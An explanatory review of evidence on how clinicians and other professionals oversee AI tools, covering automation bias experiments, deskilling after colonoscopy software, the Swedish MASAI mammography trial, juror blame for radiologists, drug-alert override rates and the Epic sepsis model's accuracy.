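A tool can also become less accurate after a hospital has tested it, for example because the patients change or a sensor develops a fault. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) examined whether physicians would notice. The 48 participants listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from what they believed was an AI system. The instructions gave its accuracy as 96%. The researchers had actually set the recommendations by hand to control how often they were wrong. Over four blocks of ten recordings, the tool's reliability fell from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%.

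Joint accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, participants did worse than the tool. In the later blocks, they did better than the tool but worse than participants who judged the recordings before seeing its answer. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight could count as successful if the pair beats the tool, or if it does no worse than the unaided person. Participants missed the first standard in the first block and the second in the later blocks.

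The tool was wrong about every recording in the last block, so *p* is zero in the formula for joint accuracy, which leaves only *c*. The joint accuracy of 58% is therefore also the correction rate, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants reported without prompting that the tool had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed a decline. The procedure never revealed the right answers, so participants could detect the problem only by trusting their own ears over the tool. Instead, many seem to have doubted themselves. Those who judged first became less confident in their first answers as the tool got worse, although those answers did not become less accurate. Their confidence also dropped before their trust in the tool did. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that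 the advertised 96% accuracy contributed, but they did not test this by varying the figure.

The sample and the design limit how far the 58% applies to hospitals. Over a third of the participants were final-year medical students, and none had a patient or vital signs to examine. The blocks always came in the same order, so everyone used the tool at its best first and had reason to trust it. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign of malfunction, and this may have confused people. Confusion alone probably doesn't explain the 58%, though, because those who judged first got the same mismatched material before the tool answered, and their unaided accuracy held up. Total failure is also rare, and the errors of a tool that misses only one kind of murmur would probably be harder to notice.

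A physician sees one patient at a time, while a hospital or provider can compare thousands of recommendations with later diagnoses. Schlicker and colleagues therefore suggest that hospitals and providers may need to share accountability for malfunctions. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the medical evidence, that for now a physician may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a right one. Sánchez also cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

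### Judging before seeing the tool's answer

An obvious remedy is to make people commit to a judgment before they see the tool's recommendation. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing technique, because it forces people to examine the evidence first. In the heart-sound experiment, half the participants had to record a classification and their confidence in it, then saw the recommendation and could revise both. The other half saw the recommendation at the start.

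Judging before seeing the tool's answer did not improve joint accuracy overall. In the last block, people who judged first were right 52% of the time, while those who saw the tool's answer first were right 65% of the time, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. With 24 people in each group and wide differences between individuals, the margin of error on that 12.5-point difference is roughly 14 points either way. The last block therefore doesn't support judging first as a remedy, though it doesn't establish that judging first does harm.

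It does show how the remedy can fail. In the last block, any participant whose first answer was right disagreed with the tool. Final accuracy was lower than first-answer accuracy, so participants must have given up correct answers after the tool contradicted them.

By contrast, Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which both physicians and lay people deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own judgment. The effect among physicians was particularly strong when they saw a language model's explanation first. Order may matter less with the heart-sound tool because it gave only a one-word verdict, which leaves less to absorb than a fluent explanation. Participants in the heart-sound study also rated their own ability to interpret heart sounds as middling, and people who are unsure of a first answer may abandon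 it easily. Neither explanation for the difference has been tested directly.

Schlicker and colleagues add that judging first may still help physicians keep their diagnostic skills, at the price of more time per case.

### Training physicians to expect errors

Training might help people hold on to a correct judgment. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes these errors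 as subtle but identifiable by trained doctors.

About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors in three of the six cases averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference across all six cases was 14 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the groups did equally well on the three cases where both had the same good advice, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points.

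The errors still affected these physicians despite their training. But as Sánchez points out, no untrained group received the same errors, so the training may have reduced their effect.

A later trial tested cues shown to physicians during the task. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* again gave AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. A randomly selected group of the 72 participants also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was averaged across three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

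The traffic light moves part of the checking from the physician to other models, and the trial may overstate how well this works. The researchers inserted the errors on purpose, so the three rating models were not especially likely to make the same ones. If models tend to make the same mistakes on hard cases, the light could turn green for a real error. The trial also tested the cues together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

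A plain warning is easier to provide than either measure. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had received information about errors said afterwards that they had detected some, compared with 81.6% of the others. Both shares are far above the 37.5% in the heart-sound experiment, which suggests that noticing errors depends heavily on the task. Users also have to reject the bad advice, and participants who accepted more of it tended to find the tool more helpful.

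### When the error is in plain sight

In most of these experiments, a person who lets a wrong answer stand may have missed the error or may have seen it and deferred. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, made the error easy to see to isolate deference. Their participants were 1,339 Greek teachers rather than clinicians. Each teacher saw one student exercise with five answers, a list showing which were correct, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The 5 was too low in the harsh version, where four answers were correct and the fair grade was 8, and too high in the lenient version, where one answer was correct and the fair grade was 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system.

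The outcome was the distance between the teacher's own grade and the fair one. When the proposed grade of 5 was too harsh, this distance averaged 1.39 points if the grade was labeled as a colleague's and 1.59 if it was labeled as the AI's. The raw difference is 0.2 points, or 14%, but it grew to 0.3 points, the 22% that Goulas and colleagues report, after adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, subject and county. When the proposed grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, although the margin of error was too wide to rule out a moderate one.

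Teachers also checked poorly under either label. A teacher who accepted the 5 would have been 3 points off. With the correct answers marked in front of them, teachers were still 1.4 to 1.9 points off on average, so roughly half the error remained even when a colleague had supposedly made it. Physicians may not distinguish between the two sources at all. Sánchez describes an earlier experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed their diagnostic accuracy about as much whether it supposedly came from an AI or from a human expert.

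In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou explains the asymmetry this way: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." This explanation is less well supported than the main result, because teachers answered questions about the grader's ability after they had graded and may have answered partly to justify their grading. The paper is also inconsistent, reporting in one passage that teachers credited the AI with less ability than a colleague in both versions, and in another that the AI label raised perceived ability in the harsh version.

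The AI label had a clear effect among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, but not among older teachers, those without postgraduate degrees or those less confident with technology. A school that picks its keenest AI users to check AI output might therefore pick people who defer to it more. However, the differences between the groups are uncertain because some of the intervals overlap. The task was also artificially easy, and teachers with many scripts to mark might defer more or rely more on their own judgment.

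### Why one test does not last

Most of this evidence comes from a single session with an unfamiliar tool. After months of use, a nurse may have learned where the tool fails, stopped checking it or begun to ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi split the effect of a tool into parts that a test can measure separately. Invented figures for four groups of clinicians, all measured in the sixth month after a tool arrives, illustrate this split.

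| Clinicians' history with the tool | Accuracy in month six |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 70% |
| Got it for the first time in month six | 80% |
| Had it from the start | 74% |
| Had it from the start and lost it in month six | 66% |

The immediate effect compares first-time users with clinicians who never had the tool, and here it is a gain of 10 points. The habituation effect compares long-term users with first-time users, a loss of 6 points. The two add up to the global effect, the difference between always and never having the tool:

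global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect = 10 − 6 = 4 points

An ordinary trial comparing a group that has the tool with one that does not would show the 4 points. The hospital would not learn that the tool had once been worth 10, or that refresher training might recover some of the difference. A tool might also do harm at first and help once people have learned to use it. A short trial could then lead a hospital to reject it, when practice on test cases might have solved the problem.

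The skilling effect is the change in clinicians' unaided judgment after using the tool. It is calculated by comparing clinicians who have just lost access to the tool with those who never had it. Here, those who had just lost access did 4 points worse.

Wang and Baiocchi's "stepped double wedge" trial is designed to estimate all four effects. It combines groups that always or never have the tool with groups that gain or lose it at staggered times. With five periods, the smallest version needs ten people, one for each possible schedule, and a useful trial would need many more.

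Fewer people stay in the always and never groups as the trial goes on, so the estimate of the global effect becomes less precise. Wang and Baiocchi accept that a simple two-group trial may be the better choice when few clinicians are available.

Another common design randomizes, for each patient, whether the clinician sees the tool's advice. It uses every decision efficiently, but the unassisted decisions come from clinicians whom the tool may already have influenced. A physician who sees advice for half her patients may also develop a weaker habit of using it than one who sees it for all of them. Joint Activity Testing can have a similar problem when the same nurse moves between displays, because a bad prediction in one case may make her more suspicious in the next.

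The proposal assumes that the tool stays the same throughout and gives a single recommendation for each decision, which rules out a chatbot that its provider keeps updating.

### Colonoscopies without the tool

The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software that marks suspicious areas on the screen helps while it is running. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, physicians found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it.

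Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI software at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced it. In the three months before, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). In the three months after, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the second period.

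This looks like a loss of skill, but the study compared two periods, not clinicians with different histories in the same period. The season, workload or mix of patients may also have changed. For instance, once the software was available, the centres may have examined a different sort of patient without it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences and the association remained, but adjustment can't account for causes that nobody recorded. A comparison group of endoscopists who had not yet received the software, measured in the same months, would have made the result much stronger. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss of skill lasts.

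Even if the loss is real, the software might still benefit patients overall. If the trial's gain of 14.4 points and the Polish centres' loss of 6 points are both taken at face value, more patients would have an adenoma found as long as the software was running in at least 30% of procedures. This is only a rough guide, because the figures come from different hospitals with different starting rates. The patients worse off would be those examined when the software is unavailable, and they would have no way of knowing that their endoscopist had become less watchful.

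Sánchez suggests that units using such software regularly audit how well their staff perform without it, but says nobody yet knows how often to do this or how many cases to include. By a standard statistical calculation, a unit would need about 820 unassisted procedures before and another 820 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. That is somewhat more than the four Polish centres had between them. An audit of that size could reveal a decline across the group, but it could not identify which endoscopists had lost skill, because each one at the Polish centres performed an average of about 42 procedures before and 34 after.

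## Breast screening in Sweden: a trial of the whole workflow

Before a health service introduces an AI tool, it needs to know how far the tool can mislead staff and whether the new way of working finds more disease than the old one. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested the second question for breast screening in southwest Sweden. It randomly assigned about 105,900 women to one of two complete systems for reading their X-ray images, then followed them for two years to see which cancers each system had missed.

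In most European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, because one may catch a cancer that the other overlooks. This takes a lot of specialists' time. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that radiologists in the German programme read hundreds of images a week, most without any sign of cancer. People searching for a rare target tend to miss it under these conditions.

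### Sorting images between one reader and two

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a workflow in which a commercial program, Transpara version 1.7.0, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without the software.

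The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but these marks stayed hidden until the radiologist had read the image and turned them on. A radiologist who was unsure could refer the case to a consensus meeting of two colleagues. The software never recalled or cleared a woman by itself.

The developers calibrated the scale so that each score would cover about a tenth of examinations. In the trial, 7.2% scored 10, so more than nine in ten women in the AI group had their examinations read by only one radiologist. The researchers also told radiologists to recall women in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

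Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the scores to influence their reading. They hoped for a "beneficial bias", with fewer false alarms on low-risk images and fewer missed cancers on high-risk ones. The danger is that a cancer with a low score gets only one reader, who has just seen a score suggesting that cancer is unlikely.

Sixteen radiologists took part. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's images to read. The software failed to analyse 342 examinations in the AI group. Radiologists read these in the ordinary way, but the researchers still counted them in the AI group, so the results include the effect of software failures.

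### What the trial found

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The table combines them with the earlier figures and with case counts from *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026).

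| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among those recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
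| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found 29% more cancers with AI support (95% interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. The 44% refers to readings, not hours, so the percentage of time saved could be larger or smaller.

The detection rate alone can't show how many cancers a system misses. If a radiologist overlooks a tumour, the woman gets a normal result, and nobody knows about the error until she has symptoms or comes back for her next screening. A system could also raise its detection rate by finding more slow-growing tumours while missing more dangerous ones. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next round and tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening.

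The interval cancer results came out nearly five years after the trial began. Women joined between April 2021 and December 2022, and an interim safety analysis followed in 2023. The lowest acceptable result was more than 3 cancers found per 1,000 women, according to the abstract reproduced by ScreenPoint Medical (2024), the company behind Transpara. That was a low requirement, given that the control group reached about 5. The analysis of detection in all participants came out in February 2025. Counting the interval cancers required two years of follow-up for every woman, plus time for the cancer registry to record the cases, and Gommers and colleagues published the results in January 2026.

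### What "non-inferior" means here

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the existing one. The researchers had to decide beforehand how much worse would be acceptable, and they chose 20%. The result depends on the ratio of the two interval cancer rates:

ratio = 1.55 / 1.76 = 0.88

AI-supported reading would pass if the whole 95% interval for this ratio lay below 1.20. The interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported reading passed narrowly. At the upper limit, AI support would lead to about 0.3 more interval cancers per 1,000 women. Whether a 44% cut in readings is worth that risk is a value judgement.

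The interval also includes 1, so the trial does not establish that AI support prevents interval cancers. ecancer reports the 12% difference as a reduction caused by AI, while the expert position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* correctly calls it non-significant. By a standard calculation, a trial would need more than half a million women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of that size.

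Interval cancers are also an imprecise measure of reading errors, because many could not have been seen at screening. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, reviewed 119 cases from a Swiss programme. Radiologists found signs of cancer in the earlier images of only 37 (31%). If the share in Sweden is similar, a system that missed 50% more of the visible cancers would raise the total number of interval cancers by only about 16%, which is still within the 20% margin.

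### The extra cancers

Sensitivity is the share of all cancers that screening found, which was 338 of 420 with AI support and 262 of 355 without it. The AI group had 65 more diagnoses in total, although random assignment should have produced two groups with about the same number of cancers. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers.

Chance may account for some of these, but probably not all. Some will be cancers that would otherwise have appeared at the next screening or later, and finding those early is the purpose of screening. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman. Overdiagnosed cancers count as successes in the sensitivity figure, so part of the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% could come from diagnoses that helped no one.

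The types of tumour found are mostly reassuring. Low-grade in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are a common source of overdiagnosis, did not increase. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. If the software mainly brought diagnoses forward, the AI group should have fewer cancers at the next screening round, so later results would help to separate early detection from overdiagnosis. As Sánchez notes, neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer was an endpoint of the trial.

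The trial also had no group in which one radiologist read each image without AI, and none in which the model decided alone. It therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the scores, the marks or the choice of images for a second reader, or whether the radiologists and the model together did better than the model would have alone.

Other ways of combining radiologists and AI have led to smaller increases in cancer detection. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, radiologists did not see the AI's results, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. An image with a high enough AI score went to a consensus meeting even if no radiologist had selected it. Hernström and colleagues report that in this study and one in Hungary, AI and a single radiologist together found only 4% to 5% more cancers than two radiologists without AI. The studies used different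 software, so the workflow may not explain the whole difference from MASAI's 29% increase.

Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled MASAI with two other prospective trials and found a detection ratio of 1.13 (interval 0.83 to 1.55). They conclude that accuracy varies too much between studies for a new programme to assume the same results without local testing. MASAI used one make of X-ray machine and mostly experienced readers, 11 of whom read more than 5,000 examinations a year.

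### Radiologists who received wrong suggestions

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, seems to support the opposite conclusion. In it, 27 radiologists read mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

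| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

The two findings are compatible. Dratsch and colleagues measured how people respond to an error, while MASAI measured the net effect of all the software's outputs, right and wrong, so its figures include any harm from automation bias. The radiologists in MASAI may have followed some bad scores and still found more cancers overall, because good scores and marks helped them more often.

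Joint accuracy depends heavily on how often the suggestions are wrong. They were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, which gives the inexperienced radiologists a joint accuracy of about 62%. If only 5% had been wrong and the radiologists had responded in the same way, it would have been about 77%. The experiment's average therefore reflects a much worse tool than a hospital would buy.

The form of the output differed too. Dratsch's radiologists saw a proposed answer on the same scale they used. In MASAI, the software gave a risk score, such as 9, that did not indicate whether to recall the woman, and it showed its marks only after the radiologist had read the image. The MASAI radiologists often disagreed with the software. They were instructed to recall all but obvious false alarms in the highest risk group, but recalled women after only 38.9% of its 655 examinations.

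Those 400 or so dismissals show that radiologists could resist a false alarm, but they are little evidence of how radiologists respond to the opposite error, a low score on an image that contains a cancer. Experiments with deliberate errors, such as Dratsch's or Joint Activity Testing, can measure that response directly. In MASAI, a cancer missed this way would show up only among the interval cancers.

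MASAI's radiologists also had time to learn and could find out what happened to the women they recalled. Hernström and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the detection advantage with AI support grew from 20% among the first 80,000 women to 29% overall. The published rates imply that in the last quarter of the trial, screening found about 7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 4.5 without it. The rate without AI support had been 5.1 earlier in the trial, and its fall explains part of the widening gap.

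That fall is small enough to be chance. But the same radiologists read mammograms for both groups, and the Polish colonoscopy study suggests that working with AI can make doctors less careful without it. If that happened here, the control group would have looked worse and the AI group's advantage larger. A separate group of radiologists who never used the software would have made it possible to check.

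### When the software changes after the trial

MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. Version 2.1 became available for clinical use in December 2024, more than a year before the interval cancer results appeared. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on 117,709 examinations with known outcomes from the Norwegian screening programme.

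Version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of the 737 cancers that Norwegian radiologists had found at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rules, the update would have reduced the number of those cancers with only one reader from 95 to 48.

The new version does not improve every score, though. It moved 58 cancers up to a score of 10 but moved 11 down from it, and radiologists had rated three of those 11 as at least moderately suspicious. Among the 200 interval cancers, 23 moved up to a score of 10 and 24 moved down from it, so the total with that score went from 90 to 89. The new version also gave a 10 to 963 of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, up from 774. Two readers who also had a warning from the software might recall more such women, but Larsen and colleagues could not test this because no radiologist saw the scores. They describe the net benefit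 as unknown.

MASAI therefore remains good evidence that this workflow can succeed, but its exact figures were measured with version 1.7. Repeating the trial for every update would be impractical, since the next version would probably be released before the results were ready. Running old images through the new version, as Larsen and colleagues did, is quick and shows which examinations get a different score. A programme could then test its own radiologists on those examinations, which would be far cheaper than another trial of 100,000 women. Neither step would show whether radiologists become less careful with low-risk images after a run of more accurate scores.

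The share of examinations that get two readers can vary even without a software update. Version 1.7 gave a score of 10 to 7.2% of examinations in MASAI and 10.1% in Norway, where the centres used a different make of X-ray machine and screened women aged 50 to 69. So a programme that copied MASAI's threshold could need more second readings than expected from the Swedish figures.

The same problem arises wherever a score decides which cases people see. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used the language model GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, as a public body might do to track political concerns. She compared eight configurations of the model, which differed in details such as whether the prompt included examples or asked for reasoning. Their accuracy, measured against human coders' labels, ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, yet 24.3% of the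 questions received different labels depending on the configuration.

Yorke then applied the same rule to all eight, sending any output with a confidence score below 0.99 to a human reviewer. The share sent for review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. The rule flagged 36.0% of outputs under the default configuration, and the rest were 83.6% accurate. Under a configuration that made the model reason step by step, it flagged only 0.9%, and the rest were 68.7% accurate. Roughly 370 labels that disagreed with the human coders would have gone unchecked under that configuration, compared with about 125 under the default.

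Part of this difference may come from how Yorke extracted the scores. When the model reasons before it answers, her method may take the score from a point before the final label, so the number may not measure the model's confidence in that label. A public body could make the same mistake, and its accuracy figures would not reveal it. The study involved no reviewers, so it shows only which cases would reach them.

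### Blame for missing what the software flagged

In the United States, a radiologist who misses an abnormality may have to defend herself before a jury. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues studied how jurors might react when AI was involved. More than 1,300 participants considered two hypothetical lawsuits, one over missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain and one over a missed abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died (Medicine@Brown, 2025). In some versions, AI had also analyzed the image.

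*AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by AZmed, which sells AI radiology software, reports that 72.9% of participants found against the radiologist when the AI had flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed. When the AI had missed it too, half found against the radiologist, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Bernstein calls the additional blame an "AI penalty".

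Information about the software's own mistakes reduced the blame. Some participants learned the false omission rate, the share of the AI's "normal" results that are wrong. Among them, only a third found against a radiologist who had missed the bleed along with the AI. Error rates also softened judgments when the AI had contradicted the radiologist, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

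The participants judged only radiologists who had been wrong. A radiologist who rightly dismisses a flag will seldom face a lawsuit over it, because no cancer appears. But she can't know at the time which of her dismissals are right, and each leaves a record that she overrode the software, so the safest course for her is to recall more women. In MASAI, recalling everyone with a score of 10 would have more than tripled recalls, and most of the additional women recalled would have been healthy.

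In the Norwegian data, only about 6% of the examinations that scored 10 with version 1.7 belonged to women whose cancer was found at screening or within the next two years. Dismissing such a flag is therefore usually correct, though it can look like a mistake in hindsight. Mock jurors were more lenient when given this kind of figure, but it would help a radiologist in court only if someone had measured it for the version and population in question.

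Whether a radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI's result may also affect whether people blame them for a mistake. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a follow-up in which 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan only after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before and again after seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care in the first version, compared with 53% in the second, although the mistake and the harm were the same in both.

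A hospital could adopt the second procedure to protect its radiologists, but reading everything twice would take up some of the time the software is meant to save. The benefit to patients is also less certain than the benefit in court, because judging first did not improve joint accuracy in the heart-sound experiment. The findings may not predict real verdicts, and nobody yet knows whether a second reading would reduce blame when the AI misses the abnormality too (AJMC, 2026).

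## Hospital alerts: accuracy and override figures that go unused

For years, researchers have published figures on the performance of the warnings doctors see when prescribing drugs and of a widely used model that predicts sepsis. Some hospitals changed their systems, but many still use tools with poor results.

### Drug warnings that doctors dismiss

When a doctor enters a prescription, the software checks it against the patient's other drugs, allergies, age and kidney function, and warns the doctor of any conflict. The doctor can change the order or override the warning. The system records each alert and the response, often with a reason, so the hospital can run a report on them later. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) used such reports to study about two and a half years of alerts in Saudi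 Arabia.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Physicians at a hospital in Medina overrode 6,551 of 7,098 drug interaction warnings (92.2%) in 2020, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023).

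An override rate doesn't separate sensible dismissals from mistakes, and the logged reasons help only a little. The most common reasons in Medina were that the physician would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). So in about 60% of overrides, physicians said they were following the advice in some form. If those cases weren't counted as overrides, the rate would be about 37%. But the log doesn't show whether physicians did what they said, and some may have chosen whichever reason closed the window fastest.

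Reviewers have to check patients' charts to find out whether overrides were justified. Across the 23 studies, they judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. Even when most overrides are appropriate, clinicians can dismiss most of the useful warnings. In one study of dose warnings, clinicians overrode 93%, and reviewers judged 88.8% of those overrides appropriate. At those rates, clinicians would rightly dismiss about 826 of every 1,000 warnings, wrongly dismiss 104 and accept 70. Even if all 70 deserved acceptance, clinicians would have dismissed 104 of the 174 useful warnings, or 60%.

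The false alarms may contribute to those mistakes. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* argues that they can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also overlook warnings that could prevent harm. The study looks for false alarms by checking whether the patient has already tolerated the drug. Physicians in Medina sometimes gave prior tolerance as their reason for an override, so a hospital could use its own log to find warnings it no longer needs to show for a particular patient.

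Some organisations have removed unimportant alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, where interaction alerts had been screened in this way. Between 2009 and 2011, prescribers there accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts, compared with under 8% in Medina. The settings differ too much to credit the screening with the whole gap. Comparing the same practices before and after screening would give better evidence.

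Screening also left some dangerous overrides. The researchers sampled 496 overrides from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, and judged 32% of the overrides inappropriate. These exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure and heart damage. The share is probably lower across all prescribers, because the sample came only from those who overrode most often.

Override rates above 90% so many years later suggest that thorough retuning is uncommon. This evidence is indirect, because override rates exclude alerts that hospitals have removed. Removing all alerts would not make sense, since *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts* cites reductions in medication errors of up to 81% among inpatients.

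### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the body's organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it, and early treatment saves lives, but its first signs are easy to miss. More than half of American hospitals and health systems use record software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model to predict sepsis.

The model combines information from a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100, which it updates every 15 minutes. Each hospital sets a threshold and decides who receives an alert when a score crosses it. The nurse, doctor or emergency team who gets the alert then decides whether to examine the patient, order tests or start antibiotics.

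In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* summarises the results. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. For a randomly chosen pair of patients, one with sepsis and one without, it would give the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

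At a threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552). Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have to assess eight patients to find one case. If they reassessed a patient at every alert, looking for sepsis that would develop within four hours, they would need 109 assessments to find one case.

The model missed 1,709 patients with sepsis, but clinicians gave about 60% of them antibiotics in time. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated promptly, which is 7% of all sepsis cases, or one for every 38 patients flagged. The hospital could have treated at most 183 more patients in time by acting on the alerts, because staff would have had to pick those patients out from the false alarms.

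### Why Epic's figure was higher

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, gives two reasons for the difference. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently. It also dated the start of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In MedCity News (2021), Wong said the model had in effect learned which patients would be billed for sepsis.

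The first version also used antibiotics as an input. If a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, the patient's score may rise at 12:15. A test that includes every score during the stay will count this as a correct prediction, although the doctor learned nothing from it. The Michigan researchers removed scores that came too late to be useful.

*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a later study that examined this timing problem more closely in 77,000 adults at the university's hospitals. The model appeared accurate on predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis. When the researchers used only data from before that point, it did no better than a coin toss.

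Singh criticized Epic for choosing a definition that was not clinically meaningful, but did not accuse it of a faulty analysis. The two AUCs measure different things, and the lower one is more relevant to a hospital that wants a warning before its doctors suspect anything.

Epic disputed the Michigan findings in a statement reported in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals need to do first. It said their threshold suited an emergency team trying to catch as many cases as possible, and that doctors and nurses on a ward should use a higher one. It also pointed to the 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

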